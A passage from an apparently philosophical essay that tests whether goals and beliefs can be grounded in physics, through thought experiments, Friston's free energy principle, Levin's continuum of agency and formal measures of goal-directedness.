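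The ultra-scientist could in principle avoid mentioning the endpoint by listing all the release settings after which the blob goes left, since those settings determine where the ball comes out. But the surface is so rugged that the list would follow no visible pattern, whereas "the blob ends up under the ball" is short. If every ball released to the left came out on the left, she could describe the blob just as simply in terms of causes and would have no use for a goal.

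So far her reasoning includes something like goals but nothing like beliefs. If she applied it to Sally, who usually ends up with her marble, she would make the same mistake as young children and predict that Sally will go to the box where the marble is now.

### False belief from a closed box

In the next experiment, the rugged surface is inside a box whose front is open when the ball starts rolling but soon closes. The box has a lead lining and hangs from a few cables in a vacuum, so it is hard to see how anything that happens inside could affect the blob. Once the box has closed, the ultra-scientist switches on a magnetic field that diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. Where will the blob be after three seconds?

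Temporal interpolation predicts that the blob will go to chute 2, because the blob usually ends up under the ball. But the ultra-scientist also believes that causes act locally, so anything that affects the blob has to reach its surface first. If the magnet changes nothing at the blob's surface or inside it, the blob must move as it would have without the magnet. Without the magnet, the ball would have come out of chute 1 and the blob, following the usual pattern, would have gone there too. She therefore predicts, correctly in the thought experiment, that the blob will go to chute 1 even though the ball comes out of chute 2.

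To do this she had to consider two worlds, the real one and one without the magnet. McGregor and Chrisley propose treating the world without the magnet as the blob's belief and being under the ball as its goal. The blob behaves in a way that would achieve its goal if its belief were true, and people ordinarily predict one another by assuming the same. The belief is the most typical state of affairs that fits everything that has reached the blob so far. Similarly, in *True Believers*, Dennett attributes to a system the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and holds that any false belief needs a special history, such as a report from somebody the believer had good reason to trust. In the blob's case, the history is that the ball changed course behind a closed door.

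McGregor and Chrisley give general conditions that they consider sufficient, though perhaps not necessary, for reasoning about a system in terms of goals. The system must tend to bring about some outcome from given starting conditions, and the most practical way to predict what it does in between must be to use the start and the outcome together. For something like false belief, they add that some possible event must have no effect on the system until the outcome is due, but must prevent the outcome if the system carries on regardless.

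They claim that a certain form of reasoning is the right one for an observer in the ultra-scientist's position, but decline to say what, if anything, this implies about beliefs or goals in the blob itself. Some philosophers require far more of a believer. According to *awareness of belief*, Davidson thought that having a belief requires understanding that it may be false. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the blob understands anything.

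### How far a light ray gets

If we know a ray's initial direction, we can calculate its path forward, so the endpoint isn't the most practical guide and we don't need a goal. If we know where the ray starts and ends but not its direction, we can use Fermat's principle to work out the path between, as we did with the speed limit for the blob, but far more exactly. The ray then meets the conditions for reasoning by goals.

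An ordinary ray of light can be treated as having a goal, such as reaching a fixed spot on the sea bed, but it can't have anything like a false belief. That would require an event that leaves the ray's path unchanged but keeps it from reaching the spot, which is impossible because any ray that follows that path reaches the spot. Changing the water before the light gets there doesn't meet this condition, because the light then bends differently when it arrives, so the change affects the ray before the end of its path.

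A defender could choose a moving goal for the light. Suppose somebody aims a torch at a swimmer, who moves before the light arrives. The light goes to where the swimmer was, as though it believed the swimmer was still there. For an observer who can't see the torch's angle but knows that the person holding it rarely misses, the light now literally meets the conditions for false belief.

But they hold for an arrow too. If an assistant moves the target while the arrow is in the air, the arrow flies to where the target was. McGregor and Chrisley can accept this, since they claim only that the reasoning predicts well, and it does. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use their derivation to show that beliefs are already present in basic physics. The arrow flies to that spot only because an archer saw the target there and took aim, so any false belief here would be the archer's.

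Nobody aims the blob, yet from one trial to the next it goes to whichever side the ball will come out on. McGregor and Chrisley point out that it must somehow get this information from the ball's first movements, even though the surface is too complicated for the ultra-scientist to see any pattern. Diverting the ball while the box is still open, a trial they don't describe, would distinguish the blob from the arrow more clearly by showing whether the blob changes sides. An arrow keeps flying even if the assistant removes the target in plain view. If a boat picks up the swimmer behind some rocks, the lifeguard keeps running but stops once somebody shouts to her.

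## The free energy principle and the idea of a continuum of agency

McGregor and Chrisley's argument about the blob depends on its surface, because anything outside can affect the blob only through that surface. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a far more ambitious theory on a similar idea. According to his *free energy principle*, we can describe any system with the right kind of boundary as if it held beliefs about the world outside and acted to bring about what it expects. Friston derives this from a principle of least action. If the derivation succeeds, physics gives us a basis for both the beliefs and the desires we attribute to a system when we take the intentional stance.

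### Surprise and free energy

In this theory, *surprise* measures how improbable an observation *o* is according to some model, whether or not anyone feels surprised. It equals −ln *P*(*o*), which is 0 for an observation that was certain and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%.

Suppose the lifeguard sees a dark shape in the water. On her beach, 80% of such shapes are buoys and 20% are swimmers. A swimmer drifts sideways 80% of the time and a buoy 20% of the time. This shape drifts sideways, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the surprise is 1.14. Half of that probability comes from swimmers, so she should now think the shape is equally likely to be a swimmer or a buoy.

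Her actual beliefs may be different. Let *Q*(*h*) be the probability that she gives to each hidden cause *h*, here swimmer or buoy. Her *variational free energy* is

*F* = Σ *Q*(*h*) ln[*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*, *o*)]

Since *P*(*h*, *o*) = *P*(*o*) *P*(*h*|*o*), this is the same as

*F* = −ln *P*(*o*) + Σ *Q*(*h*) ln[*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*|*o*)]

The sum in the second formula is the *divergence* of her beliefs from the correct ones. It can't be negative. Because ln *y* is never more than *y* − 1, minus the divergence is at most Σ[*P*(*h*|*o*) − *Q*(*h*)], which is zero since both sets of probabilities add up to one. Therefore

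*F* ≥ −ln *P*(*o*)

so free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

| Her belief that the shape is a swimmer | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (she ignores the drift) | 1.14 | 0.19 | 1.33 |
| 50% (correct) | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 0.37 | 1.51 |

She can calculate *F* from the first formula without knowing the correct beliefs, and lowering it brings her beliefs closer to the correct ones. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) describe two ways for an overheated animal to lower its free energy. It can conclude that it is hot, which reduces the divergence, or move into the shade, which changes what it senses and so reduces the surprise.

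### From a boundary to beliefs

The derivation in Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, starts with any system whose state *x* changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + ω

where *f* is the system's average tendency and ω stands for random fluctuations. They define the action of a path as its surprise. If the fluctuations have constant strength Γ, then in simple cases, apart from a constant, the action is

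(1/4Γ) ∫(d*x*/d*t* − *f*(*x*))² d*t*

The path of least action is therefore the most likely one, on which the system follows its average tendency exactly.

Beni and Friston's example is a cup of tea. Let *x* be how many degrees hotter the tea is than the room, and suppose *f*(*x*) is −0.05*x* per minute. The path of least action is then ordinary cooling, and tea that starts 60 degrees above room temperature is about 36 degrees above it ten minutes later.

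This action has little in common with kinetic minus potential energy. It has a true minimum and applies to systems with friction, so it avoids two of the main objections to the older principle. But it is almost the same as the score that measures how far a path departs from a body's own law of motion. Including fluctuations makes the score more informative, because it then measures how improbable each departure is, but the tea still gets a perfect score just by following its own law of cooling.

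Anything resembling a belief has to come from the boundary between a system and its surroundings. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about one set doesn't help us predict the other. Friston and colleagues divide a system and its surroundings into external, sensory, active and internal states. External states can directly influence sensory states but not active or internal ones, and internal states can directly influence active states but not sensory or external ones. In their example of a single-celled organism, the sensory states are those of the cell's surface, and the active states are those of the protein filaments beneath it.

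The action of the whole is then a sum of terms, none of which contains both internal and external states. Adding actions corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so once we know the full history of the boundary, the internal and external histories are independent. Each boundary history has a most likely internal history and a set of probabilities for what happened outside. Friston and colleagues pair the two and treat the internal history as encoding those probabilities, much as the height of mercury in a thermometer encodes a temperature. They call the encoded probabilities the system's beliefs.

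These beliefs are correct by definition, given what has reached the boundary, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprise. The most likely internal path has the least surprise and therefore the least free energy. In this sense, the inside of the system looks as if it is working out what lies outside.

The pairing works only if different boundary histories lead to different internal histories. Friston and colleagues conjecture that this is typical, but they don't prove it. A thermostat with a single on-off relay inside is an exception, because the relay behaves the same way through many different histories of the room. Friston and colleagues do say that a system needs at least as many internal states as external states that matter.

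A belief of this kind can be false, because misleading events at the boundary can make the wrong state the most probable, as they did for the blob. But it can't result from bad reasoning like that of the people who traced routes on a touch screen. Friston and colleagues mention a theorem that for any behaviour and any preferences, some set of prior beliefs makes the behaviour optimal. The theorem would apply to these people too, which raises Dennett's problem with the lectern again, since we could always find beliefs to fit.

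They also ask whether minimising free energy explains what happens inside a system or only describes it. They answer that an observer can see only the boundary, and so can say only that it "looks as if" the inside is making inferences. This makes the theory a way of taking the intentional stance rather than a proof that the stance is true.

### From likely sensations to goals

To get from beliefs to goals, Friston and colleagues consider systems large enough for their random fluctuations to average out. They call these systems *conservative particles*, a term that covers anything from a cell to a person, provided that it has active states.

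Let α be what such a system does, η what happens outside and *s* what it senses. With no fluctuations left, η and *s* together fix α, and η and α together fix *s*. The probability of the whole history is therefore both *P*(*s*)*P*(η|*s*) and *P*(α)*P*(η|α). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives

−ln *P*(α) = −ln *P*(*s*) − ln[*P*(η|*s*)/*P*(η|α)]

We then average the right-hand side over everything that can accompany α. The first term becomes the *expected cost*, the improbability of the sensations that go with the behaviour. The second becomes the *expected information gain*, how much those sensations reveal about the world outside the system. The *expected free energy* is the cost minus the gain, and the most probable behaviour minimises it. Such a system therefore looks as if it seeks its usual sensations while trying to learn about the world.

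Suppose the weather is mild on half of all days, cold on a quarter and freezing on a quarter. A thermostat senses which it is and turns the heating on if it is cold or freezing. When the heating is on, the expected cost is −ln(1/4), about 1.4, because cold and freezing weather each have a probability of 1/4. The sensor also reveals which of these two equally likely kinds of weather it is, an information gain of ln 2, about 0.7. Subtracting this gain from the expected cost leaves −ln(1/2), about 0.7, which is the negative log of the probability that the heating is on.

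The "preferences" only record which sensations are common. A thermostat with a faulty sensor would count as preferring whatever temperature it wrongly maintains. If the lifeguard rescues one person all summer, reaching a swimmer would be one of her least preferred sensations.

A defender can reply that researchers who use the theory specify the preferences themselves. Friston and colleagues describe a simulation in which an agent looks at one part of a picture at a time and has to tell whether a face is upright, upside down or rotated. Its only preference is to learn, and it makes eight eye movements, each to the place where it expects to learn most. Like people, it is less inclined to look again at places it has just seen. This is good evidence that minimising expected free energy is a sensible way to explore. But the researchers built that objective into the agent, and nobody doubts that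 people can build things with objectives.

The theory also excludes the light ray. A ray has no inside that a boundary could separate from the rest of the world, so nothing in it could encode beliefs. Friston and colleagues exclude things without active states as well, which they say rules out *panpsychism*, the view that everything has a mind. They accept that a thermostat has a weak, perhaps trivial, form of what they call sentient behaviour.

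### Planning and cooling tea

Beni and Friston concede that following a path of least action doesn't make something an agent. A cup of tea is goal-directed only in the sense that it approaches room temperature, and we can predict this without supposing that the tea expects anything. They also write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", and they say much the same of evolution, which selects among the organisms that exist now and doesn't consider alternatives.

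They reserve agentic goal-directedness for systems capable of *planning as inference*. Such a system models the consequences of its possible actions, expects itself to act in the way that minimises expected free energy, and then acts as it expects. A person whose tea may be too hot can add milk, or take a small sip first to find out. Her goal is a future state in her model, which may never come about. This account of goals is better than the one based on common sensations because it allows for failure.

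Beni and Friston connect planning with what the 2022 paper calls *strange particles*. These are conservative particles whose active states don't directly influence their internal states, so they have to infer their own actions from what they sense. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish. To us it seems to be searching for food, but the fish believes that the water carries it along and delivers food to its mouth.

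An ordinary thermostat seems to meet this condition, since its heater affects its insides only by warming the room. So the wiring alone can't make a system a planner. Beni and Friston also require *temporal depth*, which is how far ahead the system's model reaches. They add that the tea's future depends only on its present temperature difference, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on what it expects. This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the agent's expectations are part of its present state, and the difference lies in what that state contains.

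*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* suggests a practical sign of *temporal depth*. A system that merely runs downhill stops at the nearest low point, while a goal-directed one will go uphill in a particular direction because that leads somewhere lower later. The corgi Elvis did this when he swam away from the stick to reach the beach. A marble can also roll over a bump into a deeper hollow, but only if it is already moving that way.

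### Disputes about the boundary

The mathematics of the free energy principle has changed a good deal, partly in response to critics. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that different papers had defined Markov blankets in ways that weren't equivalent, and gave counterexamples to the central result in its original form.

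A boundary can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. Suppose a noisy sensor measures the temperature of a room, and a device behind it stores the average of the last hour's readings. The room affects the device only through the sensor, so the sensor is a causal boundary between them. But even if we know the sensor's latest reading, we can learn more about the room from the stored average, so the sensor is not a Markov blanket at any single moment.

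Friston and two colleagues replied that the critique concerned an early formulation. The version based on paths avoids this particular problem, because once we know the whole record of readings, the average adds no information. It also drops the earlier assumption that the system has settled into a steady state, but it still relies on the conjecture that different boundary histories lead to different internal histories.

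Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They argue that Friston's followers often treat Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced as a feature of statistical models, as real boundaries between an organism and its world. If an infection can pass only between neighbours in a row of houses, the people next door are a house's Markov blanket in a model of the epidemic, but they are not its physical boundary or its sense organs.

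Beni and Friston largely accept the warning. They write that models with Markov blankets are idealised and distorted, so we can't draw direct conclusions from them about the nature and extent of agency. They maintain that such models are still scientifically useful, which seems right, but grounding goals in physics requires more than a useful model.

### Levin's continuum

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022), the biologist Michael Levin denies that there is a sharp line between real cognition and "just physics". He proposes that we find a system's place on a continuum by experiment, testing which way of dealing with it gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge.

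To change what a mechanical clock does, one has to alter its parts, which requires knowing how they work. With a thermostat, one only needs to know how to change the setting. An animal will respond to rewards, and a person to an argument. Levin calls this range the *axis of persuadability* and compares it to Dennett's intentional stance. We gain nothing by attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat, but trying to change a dog's behaviour by adjusting its neurons one at a time would be the opposite mistake.

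Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, turn this into a criterion by saying that a goal exists whenever goal-based methods, such as control theory or behavioural science, work well for prediction and control. They deny that this leads to panpsychism, because even minimal intelligence requires persistence and plasticity, which a thermostat has and a piece of granite lacks. Their definition of plasticity also requires that the goal can be changed, which makes it harder for a ball in a bowl to qualify.

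Flatworms provide some of the best evidence for the approach. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin describe how a worm's cells store an electrical pattern that determines how many heads they will grow after an injury, which can differ from the number the worm has now. Researchers can rewrite the pattern, much like turning a thermostat's dial, and the cells then build towards the new target. This is far better evidence that a system has a goal than the fact that it follows an optimal path.

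Chis-Ciure and Levin use this case to answer the philosopher Fred Adams, who argues that real cognition requires the possibility of misrepresentation. The answer is only partial, because a pattern for two heads in a worm with one head isn't a mistake about the worm, so it resembles a desire more than a false belief. They also mention that regenerating tissue can misread its signals and grow wrongly, which is closer to the misrepresentation Adams requires.

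Some of Levin's other measures are too broad, because they also apply to systems without goals. Levin and Resnik treat a large, complicated result from a small, simple intervention as a sign of the right level of description. For example, a day's treatment can lead an animal to regrow a leg over a year and a half. But a match can burn down a forest that has no goal of burning, and the match can't give the fire a new target.

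Chis-Ciure and Levin also measure intelligence by how much more efficiently an organism reaches its goal than it would by wandering at random. They report efficiency gains from about 200-fold to a sextillion-fold in models of amoebae following chemicals and of flatworms regrowing heads that barium had destroyed. But we can't tell from this measure alone whether something has a goal, because a marble rolling down a groove also beats a random walk. If the marble starts at one end, 1,000 steps from the lowest point, it gets there in 1,000 steps, while a random walk confined to the groove would take a million on average. That makes the marble a thousand times more efficient.

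Levin's claim in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that "a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics" sounds like Tegmark's, but minimisation has a different role in Levin's theory. He holds that a larger self, such as an organism, changes the options available to its parts so that parts that merely minimise energy serve the organism's goals, much as someone can tilt a table to make a marble roll where they want it. Levin and Resnik's criterion also excludes granite, which obeys the principle of least action as much as anything else does.

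Other work by Levin relies more directly on Friston's. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Chris Fields and Levin write that minimising variational free energy "drives" the behaviour of living systems. That is a stronger claim than Friston's "looks as if", and the 2022 derivation doesn't support it.

Chis-Ciure and Levin say that claims about a system's goals are relative to an observer and should be judged by their usefulness, as Dennett's stances are. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, also find that goal-based explanations can be shorter, need less computation and suggest hypotheses, though they may leave things out. This helps explain why the intentional stance is useful in biology, but it doesn't ground the stance in an optimisation principle, because the evidence comes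 from experiments on particular systems.

### Goals from self-maintenance

Critics of both Friston and Levin complain that their theories don't explain whose goals they describe. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same kind of statistical description. Persistence doesn't distinguish agents either, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. Friston can answer that candles and pendulums don't plan, but then planning, rather than the statistical description, is what separates agents from other things.

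López-Díaz and Gershenson look for the source of goals in self-maintenance. The term *autopoietic* comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* describes an autopoietic system as one that can maintain itself by creating its own parts. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes help to make the membrane. If this cycle stops, the cell falls apart. Some changes are therefore good or bad for the cell whether or not anyone is watching, and a part's purpose is what it contributes to keeping the whole going.

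This supplies the element of value that Aristotle and Bedau required of a goal and that least action lacks. A cell that stops repairing its membrane will die, whereas a ray that takes a slower path is no worse off, and neither is a marble that stops halfway down a bowl. A thermostat's target matters only to its users, and the thermostat will last just as long whatever temperature they choose.

The candle is a harder case because its flame melts the wax and draws up more fuel, which helps to maintain the conditions it needs. But López-Díaz and Gershenson require a system to regenerate the structures that constrain its processes, and a candle doesn't make its own wick. They also distinguish having a goal, which for them is a bias towards staying viable, from agency, which requires a system to anticipate and to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings based on what it anticipates.

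Self-maintenance seems a promising explanation of the simplest goals, but it doesn't cover everything to which we apply the intentional stance. A chess computer does nothing to preserve itself, yet we can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. A defender of the account could reply that the computer's goals belong to its makers and users. That reply doesn't work for a lifeguard who swims out in a storm knowing that she could drown. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), an essay on AI motivation, argues that the essence of agency is not a drive for self-preservation at all costs, at least if we define the self narrowly. We could widen the lifeguard's self to include the people she cares about, but then we would have to know what she wants before we could say what she is maintaining.

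## Formal tests for whether an optimiser has goals

To find out what the lifeguard wants, an observer usually has to work backwards from what she does. The trouble is that anything she does is the best possible way of achieving some goal. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number that says how desirable it is. Let *b*₀ be whatever a thing actually did, and define

*U*(*b*) = 1 if *b* = *b*₀, and 0 otherwise

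Any observed behaviour *b*₀, whether of a person or a rock, maximises the utility function that gives 1 to *b*₀ and 0 to every alternative. For example, a lifeguard who trips over a sandcastle has maximised the utility function that gives 1 to tripping over that sandcastle and 0 to everything else.

The same difficulty arises when people argue about whether a planet "should" follow its orbit. Physics governs both planets and people, so if a person can be said to do what she wants, perhaps a planet that obeys the principle of least action can too. But more than one action can fit the same motion, and nothing in the physics identifies one of them as the planet's preference. Saying that the planet wants to minimise its action is therefore as arbitrary as saying that it wants to be a whale. We can't rule out the second want just because the planet never takes a first step towards becoming a whale,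 since people also want things they can do nothing about. We can tell that people want these things because they would seize the opportunity if it came.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of goals has to avoid this trivial result, in which everything passes the test. They mention that one can do this by excluding goals that concern only the system's own actions or by penalising complicated utility functions. It also helps to compare the goal description with a description that has no goals in it.

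### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) sets up a competition of this kind, based on Dennett's stances. It describes a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. Any system can be described either way. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

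If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system with behaviour *b* is an agent:

*P*(agent | *b*) = *P*(*b* | agent) / [*P*(*b* | agent) + *P*(*b* | device)]

Here *P*(*b* | agent) is an average over all the goals under consideration, and *P*(*b* | device) is an average over all the rules. Orseau and colleagues allow agents to make mistakes at an unknown rate.

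They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses each move by looking only at its last move and at what is in the square ahead. The probabilities they report give these odds:

| Behaviour | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million to 1 |
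| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

An inefficient route is better evidence of a goal than an optimal one because it is longer, so a simple rule would have had more chances to go wrong.

The result also depends on which goals we allow. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The device description wins by about a trillion to one if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description wins by about 700 trillion to one if agents can switch goals.

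Orseau and colleagues did not apply their method to light, but we can do so with a simplified version of the beach. Suppose that the swimmer may be in any of ten places, each with its own quickest route, and that we watch ten rescues, one at each place. If someone is trying to reach the swimmer and makes mistakes at an unknown rate, the probability of a particular record with *k* correct routes out of *n* is

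1 / [(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *k*) × 9^(*n*−*k*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *n*, and 9 is the number of wrong routes each time. The lifeguard gets all ten right, which has a probability of 1/11.

For the device description, we give equal weight to a rule that responds to the swimmer's position and a rule that ignores it. We don't know in advance what either rule will do, so we have to learn it from the trials. Under this description, the lifeguard's record has a probability of about 5 in 100 billion, and the record favours the agent description by about 1.8 billion to one. If we instead send a ray of light in the same direction ten times, it reaches the swimmer once, by luck, and its record favours the device description by about 230,000 to one.

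We got that result by considering only one goal, reaching the swimmer. Suppose an agent might instead want to reach one of the ten places, whether or not anybody is there. The ray now behaves just like an agent that wants to reach the place where it always ends up, and the odds favour the agent description by about 1,500 to one. This is mainly because we gave the agent a ready-made goal, while the device's rule still had to be learned. If we also consider a device that always takes one route apart from occasional errors, the odds fall to less than three to one.

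Orseau and colleagues consider the more principled option of counting every possible computer program as a device and giving shorter programs more weight. But one of those programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and computes how to pursue it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description, which limits how strongly the test can favour the agent description. Penalising programs that take a long time to run avoids this, but then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This may work well in practice, but it is hard to see why the penalty should be exactly double.

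### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues don't use a list of devices. They measure how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. To get a prediction from a goal, they take all the ways of behaving that achieve it to a given degree and assume the most random one, since anything more specific would be a guess. Statisticians call this the principle of *maximum entropy*. For a single choice, it makes the probability of an option *d* proportional to

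*e*^(β*U*(*d*))

where β measures how reliably the system picks the better options. If β is 0, it picks at random. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is

max over β of [average of ln *P*_β(*d*)] − ln(1/*N*)

where *P*_β(*d*) is the predicted probability of the option the system actually takes, and *N* is the number of options.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is ln 2, which makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always goes away from it, because β can be negative and consistent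 avoidance is unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a windy grid beside a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best behaviour for each size. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Achieving an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent has that goal, because many ways of behaving would achieve it. When a computer searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its movements better.

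On the beach with ten places, the lifeguard and the ray get very different scores depending on what the utility function may refer to. These figures are not from MacDermott and colleagues, but follow from their definition:

| The utility function may depend on | Ray | Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| whether the path reaches the swimmer | 0 | 2.30 |
| where the path ends | 2.30 | 0 |
| where the path ends and where the swimmer is | 2.30 | 2.30 |

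The highest possible score is ln 10, or 2.30. If only the end of the path counts, the ray appears to be directed entirely at one spot, while the lifeguard seems to have no preference about where to end up. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system gets the top score if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions. The end of the ray's path is hardly different from its direction, so a utility function based on that endpoint is trivial in the same way.

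Even when a test uses the right goal, its result can mislead if conditions never vary. If every swimmer who gets into trouble one summer does so at the same place, a ray of light aimed there will score as well at reaching swimmers as the lifeguard does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening to change the system's situation might distinguish real goals from accidental ones.

### Changing what an action does

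*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already used such interventions to define agents as systems that would change their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any object could. But it is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

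They too use a mouse, this time on ice. It has a 75% chance of going the way it chooses and a 25% chance of slipping the other way, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the two figures change places. A mouse that has learned this will set off to the left in order to slide to the right.

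Kenton and colleagues add a condition to ensure that the mouse changes its behaviour *because of* what the behaviour achieves. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, it should stop responding to changes in the ice or the cheese. A similar test shows which outcome the mouse values for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so it valued the position only as a means to the cheese. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system and what each of them wants.

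Kenton and colleagues don't discuss light, which is a harder case than the rock because the way it bends does depend on its speed in the water. The added condition shows why this dependence isn't enough. Suppose somebody covers the sea bed with optical fibres that lead to the swimmer's mask, cut to such lengths that light arrives equally soon whichever way it bends at the surface. The bend no longer affects the arrival time, but it still varies with the speed of light in the water exactly as before. The lifeguard, by contrast, would have no reason to work out where to enter the water if a boat could get her to the swimmer equally soon from every point on the shore.

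The thermostat fits this definition less well than it fits definitions based on feedback. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They treat programs trained by trial and error the same way, because the training process adapts to what actions do but the finished program generally doesn't. A lens together with the person who grinds it would presumably qualify too, since she would choose another curve for a different kind of glass.

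The test works only if the system can detect the change, and its result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model includes where the lifeguard enters the water but omits the swimmer, the test will indicate that she values that stretch of shoreline for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues object that the experimenter has to label some variables as "mechanisms", and that relabelling the same causal model can change whether the test identifies an agent.

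### One behaviour, many readings

A later result by Simon McGregor, who helped to develop the agent-and-device test, makes all such tests look less secure. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start from a description of how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, including those it never receives. They then look for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined world with a signal that marks success. If no other behaviour would have a higher probability of succeeding at least once in that world, we may treat the system as believing that it lives there and wanting to succeed. The imagined world need not resemble the real one, so the system's beliefs may be false.

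They prove that every deterministic behaviour is the only best behaviour for some teleo-environment. One such teleo-environment is a world in which any departure from what the system does makes success impossible. This construction encodes the trivial utility function as a belief. By contrast, a behaviour that involves chance is never the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that must all do equally well if the mixture is best.

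McGregor and colleagues call this a sort of "no-go theorem", because one might have expected agents to behave in some special way. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, they question whether anyone can in principle tell agents from other systems the way Orseau and colleagues tried. The theorem applies to both of our examples. A ray is deterministic in given surroundings, so there is a world in which bending by Snell's law is the only behaviour that could succeed. If the lifeguard is deterministic, there is also a world in which only running exactly as she does could succeed, and that world needn't contain a swimmer.

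Asking what a system *would* do doesn't help, because the theorem already covers hypothetical behaviour. Kenton and colleagues can exclude the rock only because they first decide which outcomes to include in their model. The theorem doesn't refute a test that gives far-fetched goals very little weight, but it shows that only the weights let such a test distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't.

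Some of the alternative readings are less far-fetched. Suppose a lifeguard throws a ring to a swimmer in thick fog. Nine times out of ten the swimmer catches it and is safe, but the lifeguard can't see whether he has caught it. If he missed it, he has drifted to the left, so she runs left. We could say that she is 90% sure he is safe and is acting on the other 10%, or that she is certain he missed the ring. She would run left in either case. McGregor and colleagues prove that any system that behaves optimally can be read in the second way, as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule while assuming that it has not yet succeeded.

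They suspect that reading a system as believing it must do exactly what it does is rarely if ever useful, but they admit that their theory can't yet identify the better readings. They think the answer may lie in the limits on what a system can remember or compute. In a well-known puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she turns off with probability *r* at each exit, she succeeds with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is highest when *r* is one half. A random choice is therefore the only best behaviour for a driver with this memory. To explain that choice by her goal, we also have to know what she can remember.

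### Looking for the goal inside

All these tests consider only how the system behaves. A *mechanistic* test examines its internals for a state that represents the goal and guides action. Suppose a second lifeguard has memorised a route to each of ten numbered places and follows it without looking at the water. As long as people get into trouble only at those places and somebody calls out the number, she will behave exactly like a lifeguard who watches the swimmer. Examining her brain could reveal the difference before anybody gets into trouble somewhere else. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage of mechanistic tests, but in 2024 they thought behavioural tests were more practical for neural networks.

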